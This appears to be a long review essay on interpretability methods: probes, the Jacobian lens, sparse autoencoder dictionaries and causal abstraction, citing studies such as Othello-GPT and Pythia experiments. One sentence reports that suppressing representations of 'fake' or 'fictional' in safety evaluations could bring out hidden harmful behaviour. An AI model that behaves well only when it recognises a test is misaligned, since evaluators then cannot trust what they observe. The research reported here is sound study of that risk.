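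This is because absolute colour depends on both relative colour and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let t be +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones, and let c be +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m × t. A disc is black when m and t agree and white when they differ, just as the property in the two-bit example depended on whether a and b differed. A linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t, while a probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product closely enough.

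Whether the linear probe fails also depends on which positions it is tested on. On odd moves alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe is equally accurate for both. Li and colleagues' result holds for odd and even moves mixed together.

Li and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the network, which helps to separate the form of the information from its amount. Different games almost certainly produce different activations in the untrained copy too, so by Pimentel and colleagues' argument it carries about as much information about the board as the trained network does. But training made that information much easier for a small probe to extract. The probe with a hidden layer was right at most 74.6% of the time on the untrained copy, compared with 98.3% after training.

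There is some evidence that the network "really" represents mine and yours. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network has to play both colours. Since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players, labels relative to the current player let it use one procedure on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that took information only from the current player's moves, or only from the opponent's.

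They then changed the activations to test whether the network's predictions would change to match. When they altered one disc's colour by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors, judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe classifies the disc as the desired colour, gave 0.12. Both interventions work, so this result doesn't show that one description is right and the other wrong. The argument for "mine or yours" is that it lets a single addition replace repeated adjustments.

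Nanda and colleagues do not claim that one labelling is the natural one. They imagine a network that computes gravity, with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. Someone interested in distance would call this a nonlinear representation. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, so someone who started from the law would call the same neuron a linear representation of squared distance. Calling a representation linear therefore requires stating the property as well as the reader, and a researcher who never thinks of the right property will get a poor score even if the probe works well.

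Later studies support the linear result for relative colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies at each layer and finds that the probe succeeds even in a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the question from one small network to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It uses a different method from the earlier probes and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board layout from lists of moves.

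### When the probe does the work

If a more powerful probe succeeds where a weaker one fails, the network may encode the property in a complicated form, or the probe may have learned to compute the property from other information. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word and has learned its usual tag will score well even if the network has done no grammatical analysis.

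In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this. They gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb, and trained a second probe of the same kind to predict these tags. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

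In ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random tags, which a probe can only memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

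Which layer encodes a property better can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

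Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between extracting a property and learning to compute it because, in terms of mutual information, any probe that succeeds shows that the information was in the representation. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that knowing a language involves memorising thousands of words. But Hewitt and Liang's question still makes sense if one wants to know what the network has done to its input, because a probe that could do equally well from the words alone doesn't show this.

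A control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, when it also requires activations that distinguish the words.

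In the two-bit example, selectivity is misleading. There are 16 ways to label four activations with "yes" or "no", and the reader that multiplies can reproduce all of them. It scores 100% on both "they differ" and random labels, so its selectivity is zero, even though the activation fully determines whether the bits differ. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive. But the review overstates the case when it says that high selectivity means the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. A probe for sentiment could have high selectivity by reading genre, if all the positive reviews in its dataset were of comedies.

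A control has to test for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written reasoning, will lead to success when researchers patch them into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position, and a control that gives words random tags would not test for this. One control in the paper shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better than this control.

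### The network's own later layers as the reader

A probe reads a layer from outside the network, but the network's later layers also read it. Pimentel and colleagues mention this as the best argument for simple probes, which may reveal whether information is in a form that later processing can easily use. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Use and usability*, a review covering philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and sort claims about representation into three levels.

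At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a network's hidden layers represent its input. Baker and colleagues note that this leaves no way to say that a state misrepresents something. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later processing could use. At Level 3, the system must use the information, so that the state has a causal effect on what happens next. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels by correctness, since each suits different research. Pimentel and colleagues' result is about Level 1, while most probing studies are about Level 2.

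Whether a format is usable depends on the reader. The signals leaving a person's retina contain enough information to identify the object the person is looking at, but no simple decoder can extract the object's identity, although the person's own brain can. Baker and colleagues therefore say that one could count the retina as representing the object for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key and can use it.

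Many researchers use linear probes as a substitute for the network's own reader. A layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a property that a linear probe can read is available to the next layer in one step. As Baker and colleagues point out, this standard can be too strict, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. In the two-bit example, one ReLU unit is enough, because a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The standard can also be too generous, because a neuron in a brain connects to few others and may not receive all the signals that a linear probe combines.

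Using the actual later layers avoids this guesswork, but we must decide how many to include. If all of them count, layer 3 of a thirty-layer model has a reader with 27 layers, which can extract everything the model ever extracts from it. Early layers would then encode nearly everything the model goes on to compute, so this standard is little better than Level 1. If only the next layer counts, the claim that a layer encodes a property is much stricter. Either choice can be reasonable, but whether "layer 3 encodes sentiment" is true may depend on which one we make.

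The later layers also differ from a set V of possible readers because their weights are fixed. Usable information depends on the best reader in V, but the later layers may not use a property that they could have used if training had gone differently. They also don't label the activation "positive" or "negative", so researchers have to intervene on it and watch the output to find out what the layers extract, which takes the claim to Level 3.

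Late in a game, the Othello network may use its representation of the board without depending on it for every prediction. If it always worked out the board first and used it to choose legal moves, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the order was often reversed, even when the probes had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Yet editing this representation in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network may have several ways to find a legal move, including a simpler one that works once few empty squares remain.

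### What "verbalizable" presupposes

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build a reader out of a model's own later layers. They want to find representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a tiny change to the residual stream at some layer ℓ and measures the resulting change in the final residual stream, both at the same token and at later ones. The ratios between these changes form a matrix. Averaging the matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts gives J_ℓ. To read an activation h, one computes

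lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the matrix that turns the last residual stream into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

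Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens needs no labels such as "positive" and "negative", but it is still a particular reader. It replaces all later layers with one linear map, which is the same for every prompt. It depends on the sample of prompts, and it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues discuss extensions to longer phrases. They also tried several variants and report that their main findings did not change.

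The averaging matters most for what "verbalizable" means. Suppose the later layers multiply one entry of the activation by s before adding it to the score for a word, and that s is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the rest. Raising the entry then raises the score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, so the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing, even though the model uses the entry every time. The same kind of multiplication hid black and white from linear probes. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate a general readiness to output a word from the use of a concept in one context. A concept missing from the lens may therefore still affect the output. They report that a model with its verbalizable representations suppressed can still write fluently, although it does poorly at more complex internal reasoning.

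In Baker and colleagues' terms, a lens reading is evidence for Level 2, since it shows that information is in a format the later layers could, on average, turn into words. Evidence for Level 3 comes from interventions. In some safety evaluations, for instance, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown.

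Gurnee and colleagues make one more choice when they describe these representations as a distinct part of the model. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. Together these directions may span the whole space, in which case every activation would be a combination of them, usually in many ways. So Gurnee and colleagues count only activations that combine a small number of the directions, with no negative coefficients. They call the permitted number "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it in their experiments.

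## Features, and whether there is one correct list of them

The Jacobian lens takes its directions from the model's vocabulary, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions from the activations. Researchers look at the texts that trigger each direction to work out what it might represent. They call the list a dictionary and its entries features, or latents when they want to avoid confusion with features of the input. If a network has one correct list, a claim such as "the model has a feature for Einstein" is true or false as it stands. But if the list depends on the autoencoder's set-up, that set-up is part of the frame of reference.

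### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, in this case an activation x. Its encoder computes a strength for every latent,

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's strength:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The directions are the columns of W_dec. An activation usually has far fewer entries than the dictionary has latents, so there are many ways to rebuild it. The training loss chooses between them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form, of which a common version is

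L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the strengths of all m latents. It pushes most strengths to zero for any one activation, which makes the autoencoder "sparse". Researchers keep every direction at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. A popular alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation.

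The loss has no term for meaning. After training, a person or another language model labels a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

The size of the dictionary and the penalty together affect which features are listed. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary of six latents can rebuild every coloured shape by using two latents at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination. If the blue and square directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with the first dictionary. The second uses one direction halfway between the two, with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower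 with a single "blue square" latent than with separate "blue" and "square" latents, even though the network in the example has no "blue square" unit.

The training data matter because, without further assumptions, an autoencoder can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, can also change the result. Rotating the activations, by contrast, doesn't change the loss, because the directions can rotate with them.

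### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective way of dividing a network into features. The view behind it is known as the strong feature hypothesis, and it combines three premises:

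- Everything a network represents, it represents as a direction.
- A network can hold more of these directions than its activations have entries, because only a few are active at once. This is called superposition.
- Each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without studying the rest of the network.

If all three are true, a large enough dictionary would be a complete description of the model.

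Opponents mostly accept superposition, and they accept that many properties have directions, such as sentiment, or "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network. They object to the claim that everything does. A chess program may choose a knight move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. Some variable records the choice, but no variable has to record the reason, because the preference comes from the search as a whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A defender can correctly reply that the search still works on explicit positions and scores, which a dictionary could list, but someone who had the list would still not know why the program moved the knight. Language models probably don't contain a literal search, so the example only shows that a system can act on something it never explicitly represents.

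The premise about single meanings has different problems. "Dog" may be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and if both "dog" and "greyhound" belong on the list, it is hard to say where the list should end. Some variables have no meaning in terms of the input. A counter of how many times a program has repeated a step is a real part of the program, but nobody could identify it from the texts on which it is active. A direction may also play different roles in different computations, so that a label that fits its strongest examples is wrong elsewhere. None of this is evidence against directions being the network's basic units, because a network might have a definite list of directions that includes many no one could name.

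Finally, a larger dictionary isn't necessarily a better description. A dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, but it would explain nothing. Anyone who believes in a correct list therefore needs a reason to stop at a smaller size.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its entries don't break down into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also compared two autoencoders, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google.

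To test for completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant that they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was then counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

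Missing entries are consistent with the strong view, since a small dictionary should be incomplete, but the test for atomicity is more of a problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of their large dictionaries, treating each direction as an activation. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. The direction for Einstein broke down into parts that seemed to represent scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

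These breakdowns are partial, since the second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the remaining 45%. The result also doesn't show that the network handles Einstein in parts. The Einstein direction overlaps with those for science and Germany, but a later layer could still respond to it as a single unit. Testing that would require interventions. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

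### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and saw the same text in the same order. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

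Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Using more seeds helped only a little. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent would be active. On average, though, unmatched latents were harder to describe than shared ones.

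The result depends on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the penalty on strengths agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the penalty, had found over 90% agreement. In the Pythia experiments, agreement fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. But they attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss having many local minima, points where no small change to the autoencoder's weights reduces it. Two runs can get stuck in different minima even if a single best list exists. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one run can't be trusted to find such a list, but weaker evidence that there isn't one.

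### Networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder could also produce a convincing list of features for a network that has learned none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on each model and on copies with random weights. In a control using the trained model, they replaced the numbers that stand for each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

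A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a description, a language model used it to judge which passages had the right words marked for that latent. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

The latents themselves were different. In the random networks, most responded to only one word or a few. One in the twelfth layer, for example, was active on "trainers". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some still had descriptions that fitted well. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activity and passes it on, so an autoencoder can find real regularities, but they come from the text. Heap and colleagues stress that their result is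 about the scores, and that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models. Still, a list of sensible labels isn't evidence that the network learned the features on it.

### Evidence for a stable core

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best recent case for a correct list. They assume that every activation is the sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, which they call atoms, and that the atoms differ enough for the activation to determine which ones are in it and how strongly. They also assume that every possible set of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They then prove that any list that describes the activations exactly with the same M and K is the original list, possibly reordered. Any list that describes the activations exactly needs at least K atoms for some of them, and a list shorter than M needs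 at least 2K.

The assumption about combinations makes the list unique. In the example of the coloured shapes, blue and red never occur together, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is why a second list could describe the same activations with one latent for each of its nine combinations. The theorem also defines the correct list as the most economical one, which doesn't establish that the network's own computation is economical in the same way.

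Peng and colleagues use the theory to make predictions, and don't claim that the proof shows atoms exist. If atoms do exist, a small dictionary should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. Their guarantee is modest. For example, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the size of the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms it is sure to find. Their simulations did much better than this.

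They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. In another test, dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no shared directions and never more than 15%.

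| What differed between the dictionaries | Model | Latents | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Size (Peng and colleagues) | Gemini embedding | 4,096, against five larger sizes | 73% |
| Size (Peng and colleagues) | Nemotron embedding | 4,096, against five larger sizes | 69% |
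| Training text (Peng and colleagues) | Embedding models | 16,384 | 26–59% |

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Paulo and Belrose required a match in both encoder and decoder, while the figures from Peng and colleagues are based on the decoder alone, so the stricter test may explain some of the gap between their results. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents appeared under every seed, though some unmatched latents were also quite active. These findings would fit a stable core of common features and a long list of rarer ones that changes from run to run.

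Peng and colleagues also have an explanation for broad features that seem to split. In one sequence of dictionaries, a latent for words beginning with "a" appeared at small sizes, gave way to latents for "ab", "ap" and so on at middle sizes, and returned alongside them at the largest. The middle dictionaries had merged the broad feature into each of the narrow ones, which kept fewer latents active at once. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active latents in the smaller dictionaries, the broad feature no longer disappeared. This suggests that the split came from too strict a limit, which may also explain Leask and colleagues' Einstein example. However, each result depends partly on which dictionary is taken as basic. Peng and colleagues treat the largest dictionary's latents as the atoms and break smaller dictionaries' latents into them, whereas Leask and colleagues break a large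 dictionary's latents into parts that resemble the latents of a small one.

Embedding models may also be a favourable case, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. When they compared the two models' largest dictionaries, only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) had a counterpart that was active on the same texts to a similar degree. If there is a universal list, most of these dictionaries' latents are either not on it or not yet matched.

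Even if atoms exist, their directions may not be unique. Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is. Let the directions be a for "animal" and d for "dog", with strengths s and t. Then for any number λ of zero or more,

s·a + t·d = (s + λt)·a + t·(d − λa).

The right-hand side gives "animal" a different strength and "dog" a different direction, but the activation is the same, and both latents are active on exactly the same texts as before. Peng and colleagues therefore make a weaker theoretical claim for such hierarchies, that a large dictionary will recover which texts activate each feature but not necessarily the direction of "dog".

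### Discovered or imposed

Researchers who train the same kind of autoencoder can describe the result as something they found or something they made. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, offers criteria for telling which view researchers hold in a given paper. Verbs such as "uncover" and "reveal", and tests against a known truth, indicate that they regard structure as discovered, while verbs such as "construct" and "build", and an emphasis on the effects of architecture and training, indicate that they regard it as imposed.

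Culcu applied the criteria to five papers on machine learning. Three fit structural idealism, the view that structure is a human construct that helps to organise and predict, and none fit structural realism, the view that structure exists in nature and science discovers it. Culcu concludes that the field heavily favours the view that structure is imposed, but five papers are too few to support that. One person classified all the papers, chose them partly because they were easy to follow, and included none about sparse autoencoders.

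The criteria are still useful for reading the papers on autoencoders, which don't all describe features the same way. Peng and colleagues write of "recovering" atoms and compare them to particles that larger accelerators reveal. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective. Paulo and Belrose describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways of "cutting up the activation space", but they also say that a single run is probably "missing out" on interpretable features, which assumes that those features exist whether or not the run finds them. Because they use both descriptions for the same experiment, word choice is a poor guide to what the experiment supports.

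### A question of scale, or a poor estimate

The disagreement between dictionaries has two possible explanations. One is that a list of features depends on the chosen level of detail, as a map depends on its scale. A map of Britain shows London as a dot, while a street map shows its roads, and both are correct. The other explanation is that a correct list exists and autoencoders are bad at finding it.

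The map comparison can explain why dictionaries of different sizes differ, but not why dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds do. If two surveyors mapped the same town at the same scale and agreed on 42% of the roads, either at least one of them made mistakes or the "roads" were lines they had drawn for convenience across open ground.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by fixing the network, the text, the dictionary size and the sparsity, then training autoencoders from many seeds until all reach the same loss and none can be improved. If the lists converge, the differences between seeds were estimation errors. The finding that agreement rises with training time is weak evidence for this. If the lists still differ, there is no single best list even at one grain, at least as measured by the loss.

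Another test is to enlarge the dictionary while allowing enough active latents. If features depend on the level of detail, narrower ones should keep replacing broad ones. If there is one correct list, the broad ones should stay, and at some size there should be no new features left to add. Peng and colleagues have evidence that many broad features stay, but they expect the number of atoms to be very large. Nobody has shown that the list ends, and it may be hard to show in a full-sized model. This is easier to test with artificial data. Heap and colleagues built a dataset from 512 known features, and their autoencoders recovered these almost perfectly when the dictionary was large enough and the penalty was in the right range. The method can therefore find a list when one exists, so persistent failure on real networks would be stronger evidence against a single list.

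Both steps need a randomised copy of the network for comparison. Lists for a random network might also converge, because words are stable features of any text, and that convergence would show nothing about what training had produced.

Some structures might not fit either explanation. Leask and colleagues cite earlier research in which a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week formed a circle in the activations. One can describe a circle with seven directions or twenty, starting at any point on it. Paulo and Belrose suggest that runs with different seeds may learn different features partly because each run approximates such shapes in its own way. Peng and colleagues reply that small sets of atoms can produce these shapes, giving dates and colours as examples. If they are wrong about the weekdays, better training would find the same circle every time but still not a single list of directions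 for it.

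## Which algorithm a network carries out

A correct list of features does not explain how a network uses them. A list for a chess program might include "the queen is under attack" and "the king is exposed" without showing how the program combines them to choose a move. To explain that, researchers attribute an algorithm to the network, a series of steps that computes some variables from others. For example, they may say that a model adds two numbers by adding the ones digits first and then carrying. If several algorithms fit the same network, such a claim is incomplete until someone states what counts as fitting.

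### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. A pocket calculator adds numbers because its owner wants totals. The algorithmic level covers how the calculator represents the numbers and what steps it follows. It might add column by column and carry, or count up one at a time, and both methods give the same totals. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

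Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. They point out that we know essentially everything about a network's implementation, since we can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. We often know the task, because we chose it, but we usually don't know the algorithm in between.

### Causal abstraction

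*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out a test for whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Its example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

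Suppose we write each object as 0 or 1, so that the input is four numbers, A₁ to A₄. One algorithm for the task first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;

C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

A table listing all 16 possible inputs with their answers would give the same outputs as the algorithm, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which method a system uses. Interventions can help. In the algorithm, we can set B₁ to 0, whatever the first pair is, and see what happens to C, but the table has no B₁ to set.

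Now take a small ReLU network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes the gap between the two sums,

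y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),

which is 0 when the answer is "yes" and 1 when it is "no".

To claim that this network carries out the algorithm, we need a mapping from parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. Let B₁ be 1 when h₁ = h₂, let B₂ be 1 when h₃ = h₄, and let C be 1 when y = 0. We then make matching interventions on the network and the algorithm and compare the results.

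For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0. For a second input, (0, 1, 0, 0), B₁ = 0. If we copy this value into the first run, B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C becomes 1. The matching intervention on the network copies h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 from the second run into the first, where h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0. Both sums are now 1, so y is 0. Under the mapping, this corresponds to C = 1, which is also the algorithm's result.

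Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The share of such swaps in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy, and for this network it is 100%. In general, an algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ is the mapping from network states to the algorithm's variables. In words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and both routes give the same answer.

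The units of a trained network rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier research on a network that had learned this task, in which no group of units corresponded to B₁ or B₂ until the researchers rotated the activations. Researchers usually find the rotation with distributed alignment search, which rotates the activations from two runs, swaps a few of the new coordinates, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, such as rotations or all linear maps.

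A generous class of translations gives odd results. Suppose a circuit computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and separately uses a variable D, which nothing else reads, to record whether the first pair matches. This circuit never compares the second pair by itself. But D and the answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so we can define B₂ from them, and the translated circuit is then exactly the algorithm above. Interventions become more complicated, however, because setting B₁ to 0 now requires replacing the rule that computes the answer as well as changing a value. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would refuse to call this circuit an implementation of the algorithm.

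### An old worry about implementation

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988, and John Searle soon afterwards, argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it requires only a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄, and a simple program alternates between two states, P and Q. If we count r₁ and r₃ as P, and r₂ and r₄ as Q, the rock has run the program. Under a different mapping, it would have run a different program.

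In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also support the right counterfactuals. A program determines both what happens in one run and what would have happened with another starting state or input. The mapping for the rock covers only the states the rock actually passed through. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way, whereas the mapping used states of the whole rock.

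Causal abstraction meets both demands, because it maps separate variables and tests counterfactuals by intervening. We can run as many of these tests on a network as we have time for, whereas we can only speculate about most counterfactuals for a rock.

### Any network, any algorithm

It turns out that these demands are not enough if the mapping is free. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

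- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if they never run out. This holds for texts.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some invertible mapping, as long as we test only with values that some input could produce.

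The assumptions suggest why. Since each activation belongs to only one input, a mapping can assign to it whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When we swap one of those values, the algorithm determines a new output, and the mapping can send the altered combination of values to an activation that makes the network produce that output. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into the output. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting, since such a mapping requires perfect information about both the activations and the network.

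The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone can find it, so the paper also reports attempts to train some. The first experiment used the same-or-different task and a small three-layer network. Linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest where the network compares the pairs. A flexible nonlinear mapping removed this difference between layers, with close to perfect accuracy in all three. Accuracy was over 80% even on a network with random weights.

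Sutter and colleagues' second experiment used sentences such as "Ana and Ben were in the kitchen. Ben gave the knife to", which should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. They tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest had learned the task. A nonlinear mapping reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't solve the task.

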